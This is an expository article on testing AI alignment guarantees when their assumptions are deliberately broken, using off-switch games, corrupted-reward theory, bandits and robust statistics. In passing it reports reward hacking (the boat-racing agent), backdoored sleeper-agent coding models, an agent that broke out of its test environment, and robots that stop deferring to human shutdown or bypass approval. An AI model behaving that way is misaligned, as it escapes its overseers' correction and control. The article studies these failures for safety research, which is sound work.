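# Testing alignment methods outside the assumptions of their proofs

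## What a guarantee promises, and what lies outside it

AI alignment is the field of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Most alignment methods are supported only by experiments, but a few also come with a guarantee, a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, this bound holds", often with a stated probability. Researchers have proved guarantees for methods that learn from faulty reward signals, limit how hard a system optimises, explore an unfamiliar environment without doing damage, attach error rates to predictions (conformal methods), or penalise side effects (impact penalties). In an out-of-assumption test, a researcher deliberately makes one of a guarantee's assumptions false by a known amount and measures the result to learn how much protection remains, which the theorem alone cannot establish.

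### The parts of a guarantee

A levee, for example, is a bank, usually of earth, that holds a river back from the land beside it. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) accredits levees that meet its standards for the "1-percent-annual-chance flood", a flood level that the river has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any given year. People often call this the 100-year flood, but the US Geological Survey (USGS) points out in *Floods* that two can come in consecutive years. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

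The engineering claim behind such a levee has the form of a guarantee. Its assumptions are that the flood estimate is right, the foundations are sound and someone maintains the bank. Its bound is the water level up to which the land stays dry. Its failure probability is the 1 percent chance each year that the river rises higher. The claim therefore allows for failure in a flood above the design level. If the levee collapses below that level because nobody repaired the bank, an assumption was false, and the 1 percent figure doesn't cover that case. FEMA's *What Is a Levee?* (2020) lists poor maintenance, inadequate foundations, earthquakes, erosion, seepage and burrowing animals among the causes of structural failure, and adds that the result can be worse than if nobody had built the levee.

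Guarantees for systems that learn from data often need two probabilities, because chance enters twice: once when the designers collect the data and again when the system runs. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend a template that keeps the two apart:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \geq 1-\alpha\right] \geq 1-\delta$$

The inner probability concerns what happens in use (Ω), and α is the risk that remains there. The outer probability concerns the collection of data (𝒟), and δ is the chance that the data were so unrepresentative that the inner statement fails. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, if the data collection were repeated many times, at least 95 percent of the repetitions would yield a system that behaves properly at least 99 percent of the time. For the levee, α is the yearly flood risk, and δ would be the chance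 that unrepresentative river records led the hydrologists to underestimate that risk, which is less likely with thirty years of measurements than with ten. Neither number includes the chance that an assumption is false.

### Agents, rewards and regret

Several of the guarantees concern reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Rewards are numbers the agent receives as it acts. The standard model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what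 it has observed so far.

The reward that reaches an agent may be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, therefore distinguish the true reward, which the designers want maximised, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. They add a corruption function C to the MDP, so that the observed reward in a state s is

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

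where the dot marks the true reward and the hat the observed one. Their first example is an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent found that it could circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, and it collected a high observed reward while losing every race. If the designers wanted the boat to win, the true reward of circling was close to zero.

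Regret is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best policy would have earned in the same environment over the same time. If an agent earns 30 units of true reward where the best policy would have earned 100, its regret is 70, however high its observed reward. A guarantee may put an upper bound on worst-case regret, which is the largest regret across a class of environments. The guarantee's assumptions define that class, so the bound applies to all environments that satisfy them, and only to those.

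The class of environments must be restricted, at least by some assumption about how rewards are corrupted. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For each environment, such a class contains another with the same observations but reversed true rewards, and an agent cannot tell the two apart.

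However, a theorem's assumptions need not be realistic. They assume that the agent can stay in any state for as long as it likes, which they concede is typically false outside toy problems. They had a good reason to do so, because an agent that fails even in an unusually easy environment has a serious problem, which makes their negative results stronger. The same assumption would weaken a positive result, since the proof would not apply to the many environments where the agent cannot stay in one state.

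### When an assumption is false

Li and colleagues, who surveyed guarantees for machines such as cars and robots, express the link between a proof and the world as an implication. If the designers' model has the desired property, and the assumptions hold for this model and this real system, then the real system has the property too. If the assumptions don't hold, the proof no longer shows whether the real system has the property. The method may still work just as well, perhaps because the proof used a stronger assumption than the result needed. It may also do slightly worse or fail completely. Further analysis or experiments are needed to determine whether performance declines in proportion to the violation (graceful degradation) or drops all at once (abrupt degradation).

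Knowing that an assumption is false does not tell you whether the resulting estimate is too high or too low, as flood estimates show. The standard method assumes that the statistics of a river's peak flow do not change over time. In USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025), hydrologists identified 153 gauges in nine states where peak flows showed a significant trend or a sudden change, and re-estimated the 1 percent flood for the conditions of 2020. The new estimates were mostly higher than the old ones in Minnesota, Iowa and Illinois, and mostly lower in Montana and Wisconsin. A levee built to the old estimate would tend to be too low in the first group of states and higher than necessary in the second, although the same assumption had failed in both. The new method also relied on assumptions, which held at 137 of the 153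 gauges.

This matters more in alignment than in most engineering, partly because designers often cannot check the assumptions before they deploy a system. For example, to verify a limit on reward corruption, they would have to compare observed reward with true reward in every state the agent might reach. If they could measure true reward that well, they would have little need for a method that tolerates corruption.

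Even a complete formal proof leaves some things outside its guarantee. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, argue that a proof of a program's safety carries over to the deployed system only under four conditions: the software that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs, the underlying theory is consistent, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it, and the model of the program matches what is running. The proof itself establishes none of these conditions. Similarly, in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for holding AI agents to formal contracts, a record that an agent's payment stayed within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees.

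The other reason is optimisation. A training process that raises observed reward moves the agent toward the states with the highest observed reward, and the reward may be wrong in some of them. These corrupt states can be so rare that a randomly acting agent would almost never enter one, yet a well-trained agent may still spend all its time there, as the boat did in its lagoon. The rarity of violations is therefore less reassuring when the optimiser is more capable. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a recent agent that pursued a high benchmark score so aggressively that it broke out of its test environment. Kang and Kim make the corresponding point about proofs, that designers cannot take the match between model and deployed system for granted, because an adversary will probe it on the system itself.

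### The out-of-assumption test

An out-of-assumption test needs a guarantee, one assumption to break, and a violation size, which measures how far the assumption is from holding and is zero when it holds exactly. Suppose a theorem bounds regret on condition that at most ten states have corrupt rewards. An experimenter could corrupt eleven, fifteen and then thirty states, giving violation sizes of one, five and twenty, and record the regret each time. A run with ten or fewer corrupt states serves as the in-assumption control. If the bound fails there, the fault is probably in the code or the experimenter's reading of the theorem, and the other results mean little until it is found. All other conditions should stay fixed. Li and colleagues give similar advice to people who build benchmarks for robots and vehicles, asking for versions that differ only in sensor quality.

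An ordinary benchmark doesn't isolate the assumptions of a theorem. When a system's score drops from one collection of tasks to another, the tasks usually differ in several ways, so nobody can trace the drop to a particular assumption. Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system misbehave, is better at finding failures, but it doesn't normally measure how far a successful attack had to depart from the assumptions. A designer would want to know this when deciding how far to trust the guarantee.

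The closest relative in current practice is the alignment stress test. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the usual procedure in four steps:

1. Take the argument that some alignment method is safe.
2. Find a key property on which the argument relies.
3. Test whether the property holds, including in the worst cases an adversary can construct.
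4. Treat any counterexample as a vulnerability in the method.

Testers may choose anything the argument leaves unspecified. Shah and colleagues give the example of assuming that training a model on human feedback will make it honest. The assumption isn't limited to a particular setting, so it implicitly covers every setting, and testers are free to look for one where the model lies.

One of their case studies goes through all four steps. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to make language models helpful and harmless, and it would be convenient if this also removed any bad behaviour already present. Hubinger and colleagues tested that property in 2024. They trained coding models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and then applied the standard training. The models still inserted flaws when the prompt mentioned that year. This was a counterexample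 to the property, so any safety argument that relied on it had a gap.

Shah and colleagues warn that stress tests are better at finding weaknesses than at establishing safety, since an attack that nobody tried might have succeeded. Testers can compensate in part by giving the attackers unrealistic advantages. For example, numerous papers at a 2018 conference proposed defending image classifiers against manipulated images by hiding the information attackers use to construct them. Within months, Athalye and colleagues had built stronger attacks that defeated six of seven such defences completely and the seventh in part. Kang and Kim explain that a claim of safety covers every input while a test covers only one, so passing a finite number of tests doesn't prove the claim unless the tests are known to cover every input. They trace the practical version of this point to the computer scientist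 Edsger Dijkstra, who observed in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Shah and colleagues turn to stress tests because the theory of deep learning does not yet provide guarantees for the systems they build, and they doubt whether a mathematical theory could cover open-ended deployment at all. These tests check whether a property holds. An out-of-assumption test instead starts with a theorem. The experimenter deliberately makes the theorem's assumption false and measures how much worse the method performs as a result.

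### What a result can establish

Only a case in which every assumption held and the bound still failed could refute the theorem, so a failure outside the assumptions does not. If a levee collapses because animals have hollowed it out, the calculation for a sound levee may still have been correct. But a failure outside the assumptions does show that the method can break under a violation of that size in that environment, which is a reason to find out how likely such a violation is in use.

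Success outside the assumptions is evidence about the runs that the experimenter carried out, but it does not extend the guarantee. The method might have failed in another environment, or under a different violation of the same size. For example, thirty corrupt states are a much milder problem where the agent seldom goes than along the route it takes most often. Extending the guarantee requires a new proof from a weaker assumption. Li and colleagues urge researchers to explore whether their guarantees hold under relaxed conditions on sensors, and good results well beyond the stated limits suggest that such a proof is worth attempting.

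## Listing the assumptions and choosing which to break

A theorem usually depends on more conditions than those listed at the top. Some are in definitions several pages earlier, and others appear only when a programmer turns the theorem into code. An experimenter needs a full list of these conditions before deciding which to break.

### Finding and sorting the assumptions

The list starts with whatever follows "if", "suppose" or "assume" in the theorem's statement. Definitions need a slower reading because their assumptions are harder to spot. For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a theorem about agents that resist correction, and defines the shutdown action as one that always works, from every state, although a real off switch may jam. Many theorems also take for granted that the number of states is finite, or that the agent starts out knowing at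 least one safe action.

Bounds often contain constants that the user must supply, such as a limit on the number of corrupt rewards or, in safe exploration, on how quickly danger can increase from one state to the next. The theorem holds for the true value, so a user who enters a guess adds the assumption that the guess is good enough. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) assume that a robot learning a person's preferences from choices that include mistakes knows how noisy those choices are.

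The program may also differ from the procedure in the theorem. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the exact calculation yields a lopsided probability distribution, which they replace with a symmetric one to derive results by hand. Such substitutions are often unavoidable. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that exact Bayesian updating (the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence) is NP-hard, and so is approximating it, which means that nobody knows a fast method for either that works in every case.

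To check that the list is complete, the experimenter can go through the proof line by line and note which assumptions justify each step. If a step has none, the list is missing an assumption. The theorem doesn't need any listed assumption that no step uses. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) assume finite sets of states and observations throughout, but note that most of their proofs would also work for infinite sets, so breaking that assumption would be a poor use of an experiment.

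It helps to sort the assumptions by whether they concern the world, the data, the human or the computation. Programmers can look for errors in the computation before deployment by comparing the program's results with exact solutions to small problems, but testing an assumption about people requires evidence about people. It also helps to mark whether anyone could notice each assumption failing during use. For example, it is easy to measure how long a robot waits for an answer, but much harder to measure how often its supervisor approves harmful actions, since supervisors may never learn which approvals were mistakes.

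Testers should first break the assumption that the proof depends on most and that is least likely to hold. They can judge dependence by removing the assumption and checking how much of the proof still works. They can judge likelihood from measurements or, if there are none, from the designers' reasons for expecting the assumption to hold. If two assumptions rank equally, testers should start with the one that nobody can check while the method is in use, because its failure would go unnoticed.

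### The assumptions of the off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their theorem is short enough to examine in full. The robot is considering one action and has three options: take the action at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the switch. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for them), but it doesn't know the action's utility, U. Being off has utility zero.

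Acting at once is worth the average of U over the robot's probabilities, written E[U]. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least zero, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0) \geq 0.$$

Δ can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than zero. It is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Suppose that U is +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Then acting is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.8, so Δ is 0.2 and the robot waits.

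Reading the theorem, the definitions and the payoffs in this way gives the following list.

| Assumption | Where it enters | Subject | Can designers check it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human allows an action exactly when it is beneficial | Stated condition | Human | Only where the right answer later comes to light |
| The human knows everything relevant that the robot knows | Definition of the game | Human | Seldom |
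| The robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes | Stated condition | Computation | Yes, if the program stores its probabilities explicitly |
| The robot's probabilities are accurate | Definition of the game | Data | In part, from past outcomes |
| The robot maximises expected utility without error | Definition of the robot | Computation | On small problems |
| Asking costs nothing | Payoffs | World | Yes |
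| There is one decision, one robot and no other source of information about U | Structure of the game | World | Yes |
| The switch works, and being off does no harm | Payoffs | World | In part, by drills |

The assumption that the robot's probabilities are accurate matters only when another assumption on the list is false. If the others hold, the robot waits for a rational human even with inaccurate probabilities, as long as it considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

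The human's rationality is the first assumption to break under the rule above. Without it, waiting is no longer worth E[max(U, 0)], and the inequality no longer applies to the robot's choice. The assumption is also false of real people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

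### Letting the human make mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the value of waiting for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It equals the expected gain from good actions that the human allows, minus the expected loss from bad actions that the human allows. Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the action, and that the robot knows e. In the example, waiting is then worth

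$$0.8(1-e) - 0.2e = 0.8 - e.$$

Acting is still worth 0.6, so the robot stops waiting at e = 0.2.

| Error probability e | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Robot's choice | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Waits | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Waits | 2% |
| 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.60 | Waits | 3.8% |
| 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.60 | Acts | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Acts | 20% |

A plot of expected value alone would fall steadily from 0.8 to 0.6 and then level off. It would show no jump, because the robot changes its choice exactly where the two options are worth the same. But the chance of harm jumps at that threshold from 4 percent to 20 percent. Just below it, harm requires both a bad action (20 percent) and a mistaken approval (20 percent). Just above it, nobody vets the action, so a bad action alone causes harm.

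The single number e combines two kinds of mistake with very different effects. If the human sometimes approves bad actions but never blocks good ones, waiting is never worth less than acting, even if the human approves everything. The chance of harm rises gradually to 20 percent as the human approves more bad actions. If the human instead blocks every bad action but also a share f of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.8(1 − f). The robot then stops waiting when f reaches 0.25, and the chance of harm jumps from zero to 20 percent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a person vigilant who always asks for shutdown when it is needed, even if they sometimes ask unnecessarily. In this game, a vigilant supervisor can still lose control of the robot by blocking too many good actions.

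The jump can also go in the safe direction. If a bad action is worth −10 instead of −1, acting at once is worth −1.2, so the robot switches itself off rather than acting when it stops waiting. This happens when e passes about 0.29, and the chance of harm falls from about 6 percent to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same split with a different model of human error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. In their model, a robot that no longer defers acts if it expects the action to be good on average and switches itself off if it doesn't.

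The error rate at which a robot stops asking depends on Δ, and it is very low for a confident robot. Neth discusses an assistant, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks her utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the values are 40 and 40.5. If Alice makes mistakes at a constant rate, Rob would stop asking at about 31 percent in the first case and only 1.2 percent in the second. Neth also considers a noisy channel that sometimes turns Alice's "yes" into a "no". In the second case, a fault in one message out of eighty would be enough to make Rob stop asking.

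### Breaking the other assumptions

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, but in a setting where the robot receives a series of orders and learns from them. They proved that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. Otherwise it does better by inferring what the human wants and sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten possible actions, they gave the robot a faulty model of what people care about. A robot whose model left out some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

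*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) breaks the assumption that the robot's knowledge of the reward is correct. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework that the off-switch game comes from. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and the alternative is worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative expected value for the human under any policy.

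The sign error breaks the listed assumption that the robot is uncertain whether the action is good. The robot then takes an instruction to stop only as evidence that the human has made a mistake. Carey notes that an erroneous prior (the robot's initial probabilities) could cause the same problems. How wrong the prior has to be depends on the human's error rate, e. In the +1/−1 example, a robot that puts the chance of a good action at q prefers waiting to acting if q is below 1 − e. If the human never errs, the robot prefers to wait unless it is certain the action is good. If the human errs 5 percent of the time, a robot that puts q at 0.97 when the true figure is 0.8 will act at once, which raises the chance of harm from 1 to 20 percent. The robot would still have waited under either violation alone, so it is worth breaking assumptions in pairs after breaking them singly.

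Garber and colleagues kept the assumptions of a rational human and accurate probabilities, but gave the human and the assistant different information. In one of their games, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the human.

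Bypassing does no extra harm here, because under both policies the only harmful outcome is legacy code on version 2.0, which is one case out of four. It does extra harm in a variant with three operating system versions. When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits, the average payoff is 1 and there is no harm. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but one case in six ends in harm. Moving closer to the original assumption that the person knows everything relevant made the assistant defer less. Testing only the two extremes of this assumption would miss the effect.

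*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a blog post about corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to accept correction), relaxes three assumptions in turn. In a 100-round game, a robot told to shut down in the first round has a reason to stay on, because it might propose something better in the second. Letting the human also answer "wait" removes that reason. Human error weakens deference over many rounds, as it does in one, and a penalty for asking weakens it too. In the +1/−1 example, a penalty of 0.1 per question would halve the error rate at which the robot stops waiting, from 20 to 10 percent. The post suggests that corrigibility may fail gracefully, since most of its disobedient robots pause or gather information instead of carrying out the plan that the human rejected. This seems right for the extra rounds, but it is less reassuring when asking carries a penalty, because the robot then acts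 without having asked.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond drop the assumption that there is only one robot and ask whether robots still defer when there are several. A robot that expects a rival to act without permission may lose something by waiting, which is another disadvantage of asking.

### Whether a better model restores deference

Defenders of the approach can reply that these failures come from bad inputs. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that an irrational human is mostly not a problem if the robot knows exactly how the human is irrational. On this view, designers should restore deference by improving the robot's prior and its model of people.

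The reply is correct for a faulty prior. If the overconfident robot above learns that the true chance of a good action is 80 percent, it goes back to waiting. Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect some faults. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often its own model would have led it to obey the first order in each interaction. If the model would have done so too rarely, the robot stays obedient. Carey describes a fault that can get past such a check, in which the robot's software treats two different actions as one. Whenever the human orders the better of the two, the robot predicts the order perfectly, but after the trial period it carries out the worse one every time.

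The reply fails for human error. When e = 0.3, a robot with a correct model of the human calculates that waiting is worth 0.5 and acting 0.6, so it acts, and the chance of harm is 20 percent. A robot that wrongly assumes the human is rational keeps waiting, and the chance of harm is 6 percent. The correct model raises expected utility but stops the robot from deferring. The theorem of Milli and colleagues shows that this result isn't specific to these numbers, since their best possible robot has a correct model and still disobeys an imperfect human. In the file-deletion game, the human is rational and both players understand the game, so there is no error to correct, yet the best policy still bypasses the human.

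A better model makes the robot more useful but doesn't always make it defer. Someone who trusts the utilities in the model may accept this, because a robot that overrules a mistaken human is doing what the human would want. But people want an off switch mainly for when the model is wrong. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module rather than on the whole prior and reward function being free of errors. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human in the sign-error game could secure an expected value of 0.9. This fix stopped working once the robot could avoid the place where the switch operated.

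### Assumptions that several methods share

Designers often combine safety methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, October 2025) examines how far this hope is justified. If ten methods each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10 percent of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

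One study compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as AI systems colluding with each other or feigning good behaviour from early in training. The study found that reinforcement learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor, were vulnerable to the same six conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was vulnerable to five of those six. All the methods assume that good behaviour in training will carry over safely to new situations, except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

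These entries are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are open to question. For example, their table marks iterated amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks into pieces for AI helpers, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. The ticks and crosses also don't show whether a method fails at a small violation or only at a large one.

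Methods with guarantees can overlap in the same way, since many of them assume that a safe fallback exists. The off-switch game gives the off state a utility of zero, safe exploration starts from behaviour the designers know to be safe, methods that limit optimisation stay close to a trusted base policy, and impact penalties measure side effects against a baseline such as doing nothing. Carey and Everitt make this assumption explicit by requiring that shutting the agent down never be expected to do harm. They warn that an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would have no reason to switch it off.

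Suppose two methods each fail in 10 percent of cases, and half of each method's failures happen because a shared fallback is unsafe. They then fail together in about 5 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. Testing each method separately would find the two 10 percent rates but not the overlap, so the experimenter has to break the shared assumption while both methods are running.

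## Predicting the shape of the failure and choosing what to measure

Once an experimenter has chosen an assumption to break, they can often use the theorem's proof to predict the shape of the degradation curve (the loss plotted against violation size). This prediction is worth making before running any experiments, because the expected shape determines which violation sizes to test.

### Following the violation through the proof

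We can derive the curve by replacing the exact assumption with one that is off by v, redoing every step that used it, and keeping the extra terms. Suppose a heating controller averages eleven temperature sensors, and a theorem assumes that each reading is exact. If each reading is instead off by up to v degrees, the sum is off by at most 11v and the average by at most v, so the loss grows in proportion to the violation.

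Other kinds of step produce other shapes. In the off-switch game, for example, the robot compares the value of waiting with the value of acting, so its behaviour changes at a threshold. The table gives the simplest formula for each of four shapes. L₀ is the loss when the assumption holds, L₁ is a larger loss, c is a constant and v* is a critical violation size.

| Shape | Loss at violation size v | Step that produces it | Violation sizes to test |
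|---|---|---|---|
| Added term | L₀ + cv | Adding up errors | A few, evenly spaced |
| Threshold | L₀ up to v*, L₁ above it | Comparing two quantities | Several on each side of v* |
| Divergence | L₀ + cv/(v* − v) | Dividing by a margin that shrinks to zero at v* | Closer and closer to v* |
| Jump at zero | L₀ at v = 0, L₁ for any v above 0 | Relying on an exact match | Zero, and the smallest violation possible |

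Added terms are common, as in the bound on how much coverage conformal methods lose when the data shift. Some grow with the square root of the violation rather than in proportion to it. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, note that many robust methods for fitting lines to data behave this way when a small share of the data is bad. A violation of 0.01 then adds 0.1c to the loss, not 0.01c, so most of the damage occurs while the violation is still small.

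A curve derived in this way is usually an upper limit on the loss. The real loss may be much smaller unless someone has also proved a lower bound.

### Misspecified linear bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of k actions and sees only the reward for that action. Many algorithms assume that each action has d known features and that its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner can then estimate the weights from a few actions and predict the average rewards of the rest. If the rewards don't fit this assumption exactly, the natural measure of the violation is ε, the largest gap between an action's average reward and the prediction of the closest linear model.

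Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the related setting of reinforcement learning, even a small ε can greatly increase the number of attempts an agent needs. If ε is of the order of √(H/d), where H is the number of steps in each attempt, that number may grow exponentially with H. With H = 10 and d = 100,000, √(H/d) is only 0.01.

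Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted this argument to bandits and added a positive result. In its simplest version, the learner sees rewards without noise, tries a small set of well-chosen actions and fits the weights to them. The proof shows how ε grows on the way to the final bound:

1. Each observed reward differs from the linear model by up to ε.
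2. The prediction for any other action combines these errors, and a good choice of actions limits their total effect to ε√(2d).
3. The other action's own reward may also differ from the linear model by ε, so the prediction is off by at most ε(1 + √(2d)).
4. The learner picks the action with the highest prediction. It may have overrated this action and underrated the best one, which doubles the possible loss to 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

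This term is additive, but it grows with the number of features. With 50 features and a model error of 0.01, the learner may choose an action that is 0.22 worse than the best.

Demanding a smaller loss can greatly increase the number of queries a learner needs. Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound implies that, for some sets of 1,000 features, finding an action within 2ε of the best takes at least 18 trillion queries on average. A learner that accepts a loss of about 91ε needs only about 7,700. Van Roy and Dong's reply to Du and colleagues, *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019), likewise concluded that learning is efficient if the linear model is accurate enough. The negative and positive results are compatible because the number of queries needed to reach a fixed accuracy can increase enormously as ε grows, while the bound on the reward lost after a fixed number of queries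 rises only linearly.

For a learner that acts for n rounds and sees noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues bounded regret by

$$R_n \leq C\left[\sqrt{dn\log(nk)} + \varepsilon n\sqrt{d}\,\log n\right],$$

where C is a constant. The term without ε grows more slowly than n, so it matters less and less per round, while the term with ε does not fade. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the ε term becomes the larger one after about 1/ε² rounds, or 10,000 rounds when ε is 0.01. A much shorter experiment could make the method look unaffected by the violation.

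In ordinary supervised learning, the average squared error contains a term of order ε² with no factor of d, so the dimension does not amplify the model error. The test cases there come from the same distribution as the training data, whereas a bandit learner chooses its own actions and favours those whose rewards the model overestimates.

### The breakdown point

The sensors above were all slightly wrong. Suppose instead that most are accurate but a few may report any value. Before any are corrupted, the readings are 19.6, 19.7, 19.8, 19.9, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees, with a mean and a median of 20.0. If the last sensor reports 1,120.4, the mean rises to 120.0, and a larger false reading could raise it without limit. The median stays at 20.0. An attacker who wanted to move the median as far as possible would replace the lowest readings with very high ones, or the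 highest with very low ones.

| Corrupted readings | Largest shift in the mean | Largest shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.1 |
| 2 | Unlimited | 0.1 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 0.2 |
| 4 | Unlimited | 0.3 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.4 |
| 6 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The median of eleven readings stays within the range of the honest ones when five are corrupted, because six honest readings remain. If a sixth is corrupted, the attacker controls the majority and can put the median anywhere.

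The breakdown point describes this limit. Frank Hampel introduced it in his 1968 doctoral thesis and defined a slight variant in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). For a finite sample, *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines it as the smallest share of readings that someone must replace to move the estimate without limit. With eleven readings, that share is 1/11 for the mean and 6/11 for the median. Others, including *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), use the largest share that an estimator can tolerate, which gives 5/11 for the median. Under either convention, the breakdown point approaches 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median as the sample grows. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proved that a wider class of estimators also reaches 1/2, including those in which a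 reading's influence on the result levels off as the reading moves further away.

The worst-case shift of the median grows without bound as contamination approaches the breakdown point, which is 50 percent. In a very large sample whose honest readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a corrupted share v can shift the median by up to Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − v))), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For small v, this is close to a straight line with a slope of 1.25. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, explains that the breakdown point was meant to show how far such straight-line estimates could be trusted. Hampel's rule of thumb is that they are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, the line gives 0.16 at a quarter of the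 breakdown point, where the true value is 0.18, and 0.31 at half, where the true value is 0.43. At 45 percent contamination, it gives 0.56, but the true value is 1.34. An experimenter who tested only small violations and extended the line would badly underestimate the shift near the breakdown point.

An estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be useless. One that always returns 20 degrees, for example, never breaks down. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) explains that statisticians exclude such cases by comparing only estimators that move with the data. The breakdown point can also depend on the sample. Davies and Gather give an example with eleven values, five of them equal to 1.3. Changing one other value to 1.3 makes a standard measure of spread zero. If all the values had been different, that would have taken five changes.

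Users also care about finite errors. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) therefore defines a measure of what share of the data someone must change to move an estimate by a fixed amount. If the heating controller can't tolerate an error of 0.3 degrees, the threshold breakdown point of the median is 4/11, not 6/11. The threshold version is usually more useful for a safety test, provided that the tolerance comes from the application.

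### Algorithms that use predictions

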